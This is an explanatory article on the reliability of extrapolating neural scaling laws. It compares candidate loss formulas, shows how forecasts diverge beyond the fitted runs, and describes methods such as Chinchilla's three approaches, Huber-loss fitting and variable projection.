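# Reliability of scaling-law extrapolation when the true scaling regime is unknown

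## What is a scaling law, and what does it mean not to know the regime?

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers fit the formula to small, cheap training runs and use it to predict the result of a run many times larger. The practice entered the mainstream when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that language models improved along smooth curves, some of which spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Such a forecast assumes that the curve continues beyond the runs used to fit it, but a good fit to those runs doesn't guarantee that it will.

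Performance here usually means loss. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 10%.

Scale can mean the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the number of training tokens D, or the training compute C, measured in arithmetic operations. Kaplan and colleagues connect the three by counting the operations per token. Running one token forward through the network takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, so the total is about 6N per token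 and C ≈ 6ND. For example, the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 23.4 billion of its parameters on each token and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A scaling ladder is the set of training runs to which a developer fits a scaling law. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, validated them on models of 67 to 134 million, and tested the forecast at 268 million. That last model is a held-out run, a real run kept out of the fit and used to check it. The extrapolation factor is the forecast scale divided by the largest scale in the fit, here about 8 in parameters.

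### The power law with a floor

The simplest law in wide use has three constants:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss after training with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which no amount of scale removes. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies E with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The excess loss is L − E. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. Like A and α, E is an estimate, since nobody has trained a model that reached it.

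Subtracting E from both sides and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α·log C. Excess loss, L − E, is therefore a straight line with slope −α when plotted against C on log-log axes. Total loss, L, is a curve with slope −α·(L − E)/L, which approaches zero as the floor E makes up more of the loss.

For example, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial law in which parameters N and tokens D contribute separately to the loss, L(N, D) = 1.69 + 400/N^0.31 + 400/D^0.31. For any compute budget C, the loss is lowest when N equals D. Substituting C = 6ND then gives a law in compute alone, with E = 1.69, A ≈ 1,056 and α = 0.155.

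| Compute C | Excess loss | Total loss | Slope of total loss (log-log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 2.447 | 4.137 | −0.092 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.199 | 2.889 | −0.064 |
| 10²¹ | 0.587 | 2.277 | −0.040 |
| 10²³ | 0.288 | 1.978 | −0.023 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.141 | 1.831 | −0.012 |

Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the excess by 0.49, so the total falls by a smaller amount each time. Halving the excess takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about 88 times here.

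Drawing the straight line requires a value for E, the floor subtracted from the total loss. The points flatten out if that value is too low and steepen if it is too high. When a developer sees total loss levelling off, the loss may be approaching a floor or the exponent may have become smaller, and these lead to different losses at larger scales.

A power law also holds only over some range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes a typical curve as a plateau at very small scale, where the model does little better than a best guess, then a stretch of power-law decline, then the floor. It treats an exponent as a property of the interval over which it was fitted and the family of models measured there. A scaling regime is an interval over which one law holds with one set of constants. A break is a scale at which the regime changes, for instance because the exponent changes.

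### What depends on the forecast

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a developer can typically afford to train a very large model only once, so the developer has to make the important choices beforehand, using results from the ladder of smaller training runs.

One of these is how to divide the training budget between a bigger model and more data. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended scaling both equally, by about 3.2 times. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks, though Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. So developers who followed the earlier law were choosing models that were too large for their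 data. Smaller errors cost money too. Czech and colleagues refitted the published ladder behind Meta's Llama 3 and found that a popular method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. At that model's budget, the mistake would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million.

Developers also use ladders to decide which design to scale up. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* that the best method at small scale often loses its lead at larger scale. A comparison at one small size can therefore pick the wrong design. Lourie and colleagues used small runs to revisit where to place the normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, in a transformer, the standard language-model architecture. Placing them before each block works better as models grow, which had once taken the field years to settle.

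The third use is predicting when a capability may arrive, which Caballero and colleagues consider essential to developing advanced systems responsibly. This is the hardest use, because the forecaster must predict both the loss and what a model with that loss can do.

These decisions do not all depend on the same constants. The best split between parameters and tokens depends on how quickly each term falls and not on the floor E, while a forecast of the loss itself depends heavily on E. A law can therefore be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

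### Four things a forecaster may not know

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the form of the law but not its constants. Noise in the runs leaves some uncertainty about E, A and α, and extrapolation magnifies it. If the fitted curve is right at the top of the ladder but its exponent is off by 0.01, the predicted excess is off by 4.7% at an extrapolation factor of 100 and by 9.6% at 10,000. In the worked case above, where α is 0.155, even a 4.7% error in the excess changes the compute needed to reach a given loss by about a third. Zhao and Ren add that the floor makes the problem worse, because errors in E are coupled to errors in the other two constants. A longer ladder helps most with this kind of ignorance, because a wider range of scales gives a more precise estimate of the slope and a higher top rung leaves less distance to extrapolate.

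The form of the law may itself be uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues' law for compute is a pure power law with no floor, although they remarked that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. A pure power law drawn through the losses at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ in the table predicts 1.41 at 10²⁵, well below the true floor of 1.69. Fitting a family of laws that does not contain the true one is called misspecification, and repeating the same runs only makes the forecaster more certain of the wrong constants. Theory offers limited help in choosing a family because a scaling law may summarize what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism, as Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Runs over a wider range of compute help if the rival families differ within that range by more than the noise. The slope of total loss in the table more than halves over the four orders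 of magnitude from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹, so a pure power law visibly fails there, but noise could hide the bend over a single order of magnitude.

The scaling law may also break beyond the range of the data. If the same law holds up to 10²² and its exponent then drops abruptly from 0.155 to 0.10, the loss at 10²⁵ becomes 1.90 instead of 1.83, yet every run up to 10²¹ comes out exactly as before. No fitting method can distinguish two laws that produce identical ladders. Real breaks are usually smoother and may cause some curvature in advance, but a sharp one gives little warning. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a model learning four-digit addition, whose error starts to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even when they simulated the curve without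 noise, as if averaging unlimited runs, they still needed points from 415 upwards, practically at the break itself. Extending the ladder will expose any break inside the new range, but the forecaster still won't know whether another lies beyond it.

Finally, the large run may not follow the same recipe as the small ones. The recipe is everything the developer decides besides scale, such as the architecture, the data mixture, and the optimizer and its settings. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers typically hold these factors constant when they establish scaling laws, whereas developers keep improving their recipes. How much this matters depends on which constants in the law change. According to *Fast and Simplex* (2025), recent studies found that most proposed changes to models and optimizers shift the offset E but not the exponent. If so, a few runs with the new recipe would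 be enough to locate the new curve. But according to Zhao and Ren, a new data distribution or training procedure can change the exponent as well as E, and then the developer needs a new series of small runs. In either case, more runs with the old recipe can't replace runs with the new one.

The same training recipe can have different effects at different scales. Lourie and colleagues tried many settings of the hyperparameters (choices the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate) at each scale. Among models of 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best achievable loss; at 134 million, 28.1% did. Small models are harder to tune, so equal tuning effort leaves them further from their best loss and distorts the slope of the fitted law. With 4 settings per scale, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

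### Why real runs cannot measure reliability

A method's reliability is how often its forecasts are correct under given conditions. A large training run provides only one outcome. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, fitted models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters and predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training. The result is impressive, but one success at a modest extrapolation factor is not enough to estimate a success rate. Pooling runs from different laboratories gives more outcomes but mixes their recipes. Holding out the largest models in a scaling ladder gives a few more, but only at scales the developer has already reached. Nobody knows the correct answer beyond the largest run, or the true floor and exponent at any scale.

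Researchers therefore use synthetic tests. They choose a law, compute the losses it implies for a series of small runs of increasing size, usually add random noise, and give only those points to the fitting method. Because they chose the law, they know the correct forecast at any scale, and they can repeat the trial thousands of times with almost no compute.

Czech and colleagues tested a method that estimates the best split of a compute budget between parameters and tokens by fitting parabolas to losses at fixed compute. On the artificial law tabulated above, it recovered the true answer almost perfectly. They then gave it noise-free data from the law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published for Chinchilla, in which parameters and tokens have different exponents. The method recovered the correct exponent for the best number of tokens, but its intercept was off by 4.1%. Such an error could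 go unnoticed in real runs, where the true intercept is unknown.

The results of a synthetic test apply only to the laws and noise levels the researcher picked. A method that does well when the true law belongs to the family it fits may do badly otherwise, so a test relevant to an unknown regime has to include laws outside that family.

Two measures summarize the results of such tests. The recovery rate is the share of forecasts that fall within a stated tolerance of the truth. If 640 of 1,000 forecasts land within 1% of the correct loss, the recovery rate at that tolerance is 64%. Coverage applies to methods that forecast an interval, and is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If a method issues 1,000 intervals at 90% confidence and 700 contain the true value, its coverage is 70%, and the intervals are too narrow.

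Anyone reporting an interval's coverage has to say what the interval is meant to contain. A common technique, the bootstrap, refits the law to many resampled versions of the ladder and reports the spread of the forecasts. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this spread includes the uncertainty of the fitted curve but not the scatter of new runs around it, so the interval is too narrow for predicting the result of a training run.

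Good coverage inside the range of the data is also a poor guide to coverage outside it. The clearest figures come from engineering, where *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared 12 methods on seven datasets. On data like those used for fitting, the intervals from methods built to guarantee coverage contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under extrapolation or a change of regime, mean coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for every method that always gave an answer. Only one method detected extrapolation, and it gave no prediction for 98% of the points in the extrapolation datasets.

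## Which laws are candidates, and where do their forecasts diverge?

A forecaster has to pick a formula before fitting anything, and the table lists the main candidates. In it, L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and n is the number of breaks. The count of constants leaves out L₀, which usually follows from the task.

| Candidate law | Formula | Constants | Loss at unlimited scale |
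|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | a − b·log C | 2 | Falls below zero |
| Pure power law | A·C^(−α) | 2 | Approaches zero |
| Power law with a floor | E + A·C^(−α) | 3 | Approaches E |
| Logistic | E + (L₀ − E)/(1 + (C/C₀)^α) | 3 | Approaches E |
| M4 | (L − E)/(L₀ − L)^κ = A·C^(−α) | 4 | Approaches E |
| Two-term power law | E + B·C^(−β) + A·C^(−α) | 5 | Approaches E along the slower term |
| Broken neural scaling law (BNSL) | E + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f), with one such bracket per break | 3 + 3n | Approaches E with the last exponent, if that is positive |
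| Kaplan, two variables | [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D) | 4 | Approaches zero |
| Chinchilla, two variables | E + A/N^α + B/D^β | 5 | Approaches E |

Many of these laws are special cases of others. The power law with a floor becomes a pure power law when E = 0. M4 reduces to the power law with a floor when κ = 0, as does the BNSL when it has no breaks. Choosing between laws therefore often depends on whether one constant is zero or merely small, and a short series of noisy runs at increasing scale may not be enough to tell.

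### Power laws, with and without a floor

The best-known pure power law is Kaplan and colleagues' fit of loss against compute, which has an exponent of 0.050. It predicts that each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, at any scale. Their evidence was a straight line on log-log axes across eight orders of magnitude, with no sign of bending at the largest amounts of compute.

Their own laws nevertheless contradict one another at larger amounts of compute. If compute is spent as they recommend, training data grows only as about C^0.26. Under their data law, the loss can then fall no faster than roughly C^(−0.03), but their compute law has it falling as C^(−0.050). The two curves must therefore cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or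 take a factor of about ten, and concluded that their laws must fail there or earlier. The Beam run mentioned above used nearly four times as much compute as their estimate of the crossing.

The loss at the crossing is about 1.7, which Kaplan and colleagues offered as a rough guess at the entropy of text. Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted a floor of 1.69, but with different text and a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so the agreement may be partly luck.

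*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) reviews several sets of assumptions from which theorists have derived power laws. The set closest to practice assumes a model of effectively unlimited size and a loss that changes at a bounded rate. The exponent for data is then of order 1/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the examples vary. Roughly, a model does well on a new example if it has seen a similar one, and with D training examples the gap between neighbouring examples shrinks as D^(−1/d). With d = 20, halving that gap takes about a million times as much data. Other assumptions lead to an exponent of 1. Theory therefore gives some reason to expect a power law, but it seldom predicts the exponent of a modern network.

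These arguments concern the error that more data can remove, so they leave room for a floor such as the entropy of text. There is also good evidence for a floor. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) read points spanning about ten orders of magnitude of compute off a chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. A pure power law accounted for 96% of the variation in loss, and a power law with a floor for 99.99%. Adding the floor raised the fitted exponent from 0.067 to 0.120.

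The logarithmic curve, in which every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same amount, is a weaker candidate. It is a reasonable summary of a slow power law over a short enough range, because A·C^(−α) is close to A·(1 − α·ln C) when α·ln C is small. But extrapolated far enough, it predicts a negative loss, which is impossible.

### Plateaus and breaks

Power laws also fail at small compute, where their predicted loss rises without limit. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of ln V, which is about 10.8 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The logistic curve includes this ceiling as L₀. Plotted against log C, it starts near L₀, falls fastest around C₀, and levels off towards E. Far above C₀, its excess loss over E is approximately (L₀ − E)·(C/C₀)^(−α), an ordinary power law. A logistic curve and a power law with a floor can therefore agree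 at large scale and differ only in the losses they predict for small runs.

M4, the law that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed, becomes the power law with a floor when its extra constant κ is 0 and the logistic curve when κ is 1. To show why it might help, they trained a simple classifier to separate points on a sphere in 100 dimensions. They flipped 20% of the labels at random, so no classifier could get its error rate below 20%. As the number of examples grew, the error first stayed near chance, then dropped quickly, and only then followed a power law towards 20%. The power law with a floor extrapolated well only when all the fitted data came from that last stage, whereas M4 also worked when the fit included earlier stages.

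At large scale, M4's departure from a power law shrinks as C^(−2α), a slope twice as steep on log-log axes as that of the excess loss. The two laws can still give different forecasts when fitted to the same ladder, because the small runs lead to different fitted floors and exponents. Forecasters usually want the loss at a chosen scale, but M4's formula gives the scale needed for a chosen loss, a practical drawback that *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out.

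The BNSL allows the exponent to change partway. Caballero and colleagues start with a power law with a floor and multiply the excess over the floor by one factor for each break. The constant d is the scale of the break, c is the change in exponent, and f sets how gradual the change is. The factor is close to 1 well below d and close to (C/d)^(−c) well above it, so the exponent changes from c₀ to c₀ + c. A positive c makes the curve steeper, and a negative c makes it flatter or, if c₀ + c is below zero, makes the loss rise with scale. The law can therefore describe double descent, in which larger models do worse for a while before they improve again. The simpler one-variable laws in the table can't, because with the exponents forecasters normally use, their predicted loss only falls.

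Support for the broken neural scaling law is mostly empirical. Caballero and colleagues borrowed its form from astrophysics, found that a few breaks usually suffice, and put a "relatively high probability" on some variant of it being the true law for many, perhaps all, neural networks. With enough breaks, it can follow almost any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. They therefore judged it by its forecasts, which were more accurate than those of the simpler laws on most of their tasks.

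### Laws for parameters and data together

The two-variable laws predict the loss for any combination of model size N and dataset size D. Kaplan and colleagues designed theirs to become a pure power law in N when data are unlimited and in D when model size is unlimited. They fitted exponents of α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103. The fit was excellent except for the runs with the smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens, where the model overfitted very early in training.

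The form also implies that, for a model of fixed size with plenty of data, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as 1/D. They chose this on the grounds that overfitting comes from random variation in the training sample, whose variance falls as 1/D, and they described the principle as more speculative than their others.

In the Chinchilla law, the same gap shrinks as D^(−β), and β is near 0.3 in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. If a developer keeps a small model and doubles its already ample data, what is left to gain from data falls by half under Kaplan's law but by only about a fifth under Chinchilla's. The two laws therefore have very different implications for whether to train small models for a long time.

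When the developer can choose the best N and D for each compute budget C, the Chinchilla law reduces to a power law with a floor. The best split satisfies α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β, so both terms shrink in proportion, and the loss above the floor falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β). Ferbach and colleagues put γ at about 0.154 for Chinchilla and add that a power law without a floor, fitted to the same data, has an exponent of about 0.05, in line with Kaplan's. A threefold difference between published exponents can come entirely from whether the researchers subtracted a floor.

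A slightly larger formula contains both two-variable laws. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, list it among the forms in current use:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here γ is a sixth constant to fit. The formula reduces to the Chinchilla law when γ = 1, and to Kaplan's when E = 0 and β = 1.

The Chinchilla law has limits outside the runs it was based on. *Practical Scaling Laws* notes that its predicted loss goes to infinity as N or D shrinks, always falls as N grows, and is the same for new and repeated data. The paper's alternative has eight constants. Its three power-law terms, for too few parameters, too little training and overfitting, add up to h. The loss is then E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), which stays between the floor E and the ceiling L₀, the loss of a model that has learned nothing. As a model grows very large on a fixed dataset, Chinchilla's predicted loss settles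 at E + B/D^β, while the alternative's climbs back to L₀. Other recent formulas add flexibility in different ways, such as Farseer, whose exponents depend on N, and the unified law of Caballero and colleagues.

### Two laws that agree over three orders of magnitude

How far apart can two reasonable candidates drift once they leave the ladder? Take law A, a pure power law, and law B, which has a floor of 1.5:

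A: L = 4·C^(−0.05)

B: L = 1.5 + 2.5·C^(−0.0912)

C is in arbitrary units, and the ladder has runs at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

| Compute C | Law A | Law B | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 0.0% |
| 10 | 3.565 | 3.526 | +1.1% |
| 100 | 3.177 | 3.143 | +1.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.832 | 2.832 | 0.0% |
| 10⁶ | 2.005 | 2.209 | −9% |
| 10⁹ | 1.419 | 1.878 | −24% |

Laws A and B never differ by more than about 1.1% on the ladder. On log-log axes, law A has a constant slope of −0.05. Law B's slope goes from −0.057 at C = 1 to −0.043 at C = 1,000, so it averages about the same. Beyond the ladder, law B keeps flattening and reaches a slope of −0.018 at C = 10⁹. Law A's forecast falls below law B's floor at about C = 3.3 × 10⁸.

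The two laws are even harder to separate than the 1.1% gap suggests. Changing the 4 in law A to 3.978 makes every gap on the ladder about 0.55%, or roughly 0.02 in loss. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. A ladder with one run at each scale would therefore give little reason to prefer either law. The change lowers the forecast at 10⁹ only from 1.42 to 1.41.

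The laws differ even more in the C required to reach a target loss. For a loss of 2, C must be about 1 million under law A and about 46 million under law B. The logarithmic curve 4 − 0.389·log₁₀C, which passes through the smallest and largest runs, stays within 2.5% of both laws at all four runs. At C = 10⁹, it predicts a loss of 0.50.

One more run would help a great deal in telling the laws apart if it were large enough. At C = 10⁶ their forecasts differ by 0.20, ten times the variation between seeds, but that run needs a thousand times as much compute as the largest one on the ladder.

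Forecasts can also diverge within a single family of laws. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and drew five power laws with floors through its error rates. The curves nearly coincided, though their exponents ranged from −0.24 to −0.40. An exponent of −0.24 fit those points best, but −0.40 better predicted the results at one to two billion examples.

### One exponent or two

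Ferbach and colleagues ran into this problem while comparing optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. They trained language models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters to find a law for the final loss. For AdamW, the usual optimizer, they fitted a power law with a floor several times, changing the upper limit on the floor each time.

| Highest floor allowed | Fitted floor | Fitted exponent |
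|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | 0.118 | 0.050 |
| 1.00 | 0.372 | 0.055 |
| 2.00 | 0.885 | 0.068 |
| 95% of the lowest loss observed | 1.046 | 0.074 |

The exponent rises by 54% from the first row to the last, although the runs are the same. The limits on the floor can't explain the different answers, because the fitted floors are well below them. When the limit was 1.00, for instance, the fit stopped at a floor of 0.372, although 0.885 was allowed. More likely, the fitting error hardly changes along this whole line of floors and exponents, and the fitting routine stopped at a different point each time.

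Ferbach and colleagues then tried the two-term power law, with one floor for all the optimizers. For AdamW, the fit has a floor of 0.106, a steep term with an exponent of about 0.21 that matters early on, and a shallow term with an exponent of about 0.03 that dominates later. On this reading, the single exponent was a blend of two regimes, and the assumed floor affected how much each contributed. They suggest that the exponents near 0.05 throughout the literature may also be averages of two regimes.

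The three fits also give different forecasts. At a million petaflop-hours (3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about 4,500 times their largest run), the fit in the first row of the table predicts a loss of about 1.66, the fit in the last row about 1.82, and the two-term law about 1.90. The two-term law's forecast is the highest even though its floor is a tenth of the last row's, because its shallow term falls so slowly that the floor barely affects the loss at that scale.

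Some theory supports using two terms. Ferbach and colleagues cite work on a toy model, a linear regression on data whose variance falls off as a power law across successive directions. Even in this model, the best loss for a given amount of compute requires a sum of power laws.

The evidence from their own runs looks decisive only when they count the operations for the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary. With those operations included, the two-term law accounts for 99.996% of the variation, against 99.71% for the single-term law. When they leave those operations out, as Kaplan and colleagues did, both laws account for about 99.98%. The early exponent also drops from 0.21 to about 0.125, while the late one moves only from 0.030 to 0.034. Embeddings take up a larger share of the compute in small models, so at least part of the steep early regime may come from how the researchers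 measured scale.

### A break too far away to see

In the two-term law, the shallow regime had already begun within the ladder, but a break further out is harder to deal with. In a BNSL with one break, where the exponent increases by c = 0.1 and the smoothness is f = 0.5, the break multiplies the excess loss by (1 + (C/d)²)^(−0.05).

| Compute relative to the break, C/d | Reduction in excess loss due to the break |
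|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005% |
| 0.1 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 37% |

Suppose the ladder ends at a hundredth of the break scale, where the excess loss is 1. The break changes the loss there by 0.000005, 4,000 times less than the 0.02 variation between seeds. Averaging n runs divides the noise by √n. If 0.02 is the standard deviation, the developer would need about 16 million repeats of the largest run just to reduce the noise to the size of that change.

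A break in the other direction is equally undetectable from the ladder. With c = −0.1, the excess at the top of the ladder is 0.0005% higher than it would be without a break, instead of 0.0005% lower. At a hundred times the break scale, it is 58% higher, whereas the break in the table makes it 37% lower.

How much warning a forecaster gets before a break depends heavily on the break's smoothness, f. Well below the break, the relative change in the excess is about c·f·(C/d)^(1/f). At a hundredth of the break scale, this is 0.1% for f = 1 and about 2% for f = 2. A very gradual break might show up in a precise ladder, but only as a slight bend, which a small change in the floor or the exponent could imitate.

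Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that if a sufficiently sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest run, "there does not (currently) exist a way to extrapolate" past it. Their noise-free simulation of four-digit addition showed that even unlimited repeats would not remove this limit. The limit applies to sharp, distant breaks, so it doesn't rule out forecasting through gentle ones. But a BNSL fitted with one break can still fail at a second.

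A sharp break inside the ladder can also leave a forecaster with far fewer useful runs than the ladder contains. Caballero and colleagues found that runs from below such a break are often useless for predicting what comes after it. In some of their examples, though, only one run lay above the last break and the forecast was still accurate. One point can't determine a curve, so the runs below the break must have supplied the rest of the information.

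## How is a candidate law fitted to training runs?

To set the constants in a chosen formula, the forecaster needs a rule that scores how far a curve falls from the runs' results, and an algorithm that searches for the constants with the lowest score. Most current practice derives from three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, known as Approaches 1, 2 and 3. All three estimate how the best number of parameters N grows with compute C.

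| Approach | Data | What they fitted | Exponent of best N in C | Reported 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses throughout training | Lower envelope of the training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| 2 | Final losses at nine compute budgets | One parabola per budget | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| 3 | All final losses | The five-constant Chinchilla law | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

Only Approach 3 also forecasts loss. To forecast loss with the other two approaches, the forecaster has to fit a separate law to the lowest loss at each compute budget.

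### The envelope and the parabolas

For Approach 1, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, running each size four times with training lengths that varied by a factor of 16. They plotted each run's loss against compute C. Small models have lower loss at first because they process more tokens with the same compute, but larger models overtake them later. At each of 1,500 compute values, the team found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its parameter count N and token count D. These minima form the lower envelope of all the curves. The slope of a straight line fitted to log N against log C is the exponent relating model size to compute.

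The method can go wrong if developers measure loss well before a run ends. They lower the learning rate during training, and a model reaches its best loss only once the rate has come down. The loss halfway through a long run is therefore higher than the final loss of a run planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues think this misled Kaplan's team, who used one schedule length for every model. In their view, Kaplan's team underestimated what models could learn from less data and so favoured larger models. Hoffmann's team used four schedule lengths for each model size, and every point on the Chinchilla envelope came from the last 15% of a run.

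Approach 2 uses only final losses. The researcher fixes the compute budget C, trains models of many sizes, and gives each one D = C/(6N) tokens. Models that are too small lack capacity and those that are too large train on too little data, so the loss forms a valley when plotted against log N. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. They fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as the best N, and fitted a line to the nine results.

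A real valley is only roughly a parabola. If the exponents for parameters and data differ, the valley's two sides rise at different rates, and the fitted parabola's minimum misses the true one. Czech and colleagues show that when the sampled sizes are centred on the optimum at every budget, this error multiplies each estimate of the best N by the same factor, so the fitted exponent is still correct. If the sampled sizes drift away from the optimum as compute grows, the exponent is wrong too, and the error grows the further the law is extrapolated.

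### Fitting the whole surface

Approach 3 fits L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses at once. It looks for the five constants that minimize

Σ Huber_δ(log L(Nᵢ, Dᵢ) − log Lᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the measured loss of run i. Taking logarithms makes the errors proportional, so a 1% miss costs the same at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 2. For an error z, the Huber function is z²/2 when |z| is at most δ and δ(|z| − δ/2) when it is larger. Small errors count by their squares and large ones only in proportion to their size, which stops a few failed runs from dragging the whole surface towards them.

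Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, or about 0.1% of the loss. A 5% miss then counts 99 times as much as a 0.1% miss, compared with 2,500 times under squared error. Variation between seeds alone is about 0.02, or 0.8% of a loss of 2.5, so most runs fall in the linear part and the fit behaves much like one that minimizes absolute errors.

The choice of δ also affects which scales the law describes best. Hoffmann and colleagues found that with larger values, the law followed the small runs too closely and predicted held-out larger runs poorly. With a δ of 0.001, the objective in effect treated many runs below 10²¹ operations as outliers. This helps if the small runs belong to a different regime, and there was some sign that they did, since lines through the first, middle and last thirds of the envelope had different slopes. But it means using a technical setting in place of a judgement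 about regimes. Practice still varies, and *Skaling* (2026) uses a δ of 0.05, which squares any miss below 5% and lets the small runs keep more influence.

The next step is to rewrite the law. Setting A = exp(a), B = exp(b) and E = exp(e) gives

log L = log[exp(a − α·log N) + exp(b − β·log D) + exp(e)]

which is the log-sum-exp of three simple expressions. An exponential is always positive, so the search can't wander off to a negative floor. The rewriting also shrinks the range to be searched, because letting a run from 0 to 25 covers every A from 1 to 72 billion. Standard software can evaluate the expression without producing numbers too large or small for the computer to hold.

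The search uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer. It starts from a guess, calculates how the error changes with each constant, estimates the curvature from its recent steps, and adjusts the constants to reduce the error until further improvement looks negligible. This is fast, but it finds only a nearby minimum, and the error has many minima. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran it from all 4,500 combinations of five values each for α, β and e and six each for a and b, and kept the best result.

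Fitting from a grid of starting points may miss the best fit, even with thousands of starts. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed an algorithm that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the fitting error. On four real scaling ladders, a similar grid of 3,125 starts gave errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. Even when a search finds the best fit, other fits with almost equal errors can forecast very different losses.

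### Why the direct fit is hard, and how variable projection helps

Czech and colleagues measured the numerical difficulty of the fit on an artificial ladder of 75 noise-free runs, with exponents of 0.465 and 0.155. They computed how sharply the squared error curves near the best fit as the five constants change in each direction. The ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest, called the condition number, was about 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the error forms a trough with steep sides and an almost level bottom.

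The steep directions are mostly changes in the exponents, and the flat ones are changes in A and B. For a model with a billion parameters, raising α by 0.01 cuts A/N^α by 19%, while raising A from 400 to 401 increases it by only 0.25%. An optimizer quickly reaches the bottom of the trough, but the slope along it is so slight that the optimizer may stop with A and B still wrong. Using log A and log B reduces the difference in sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

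*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) searched for the two scale coefficients in their original units, over ranges spanning 11 or 12 orders of magnitude. In 183 of 900 fits of Kaplan's law, and 510 of 900 fits of a related law with a floor, the optimizer left both coefficients within a millionth of a starting value and adjusted only the other constants.

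Variable projection avoids the trough by taking A, B and E out of the search. The idea goes back to work by Golub and Pereyra in 1973, as *A Saddle Point Remedy* (2025) recounts. For the Chinchilla law, it works as follows:

1. Pick trial values for α and β.
2. For each run, compute x = N^(−α) and y = D^(−β). The law becomes L = E + A·x + B·y, which is linear in the three remaining constants.
3. Solve for E, A and B by linear least squares. This gives their best values for the trial exponents directly, with no starting guess.
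4. Record the squared error, then try other exponents until it stops falling.

The search now has two dimensions instead of five. In the example of Czech and colleagues, the condition number falls to about 11. With 1,024 trial points, the search can test 32 values of each exponent, compared with four values of each constant in five dimensions. A local optimizer then refines the best point. *A Generalized Variable Projection Algorithm for Least Squares Problems* (2024) gives the same reasons for using the method in atmospheric science: it needs fewer starting guesses and is usually more stable. The method also suits larger formulas, since each additional power-law term adds one dimension to the search rather than two.

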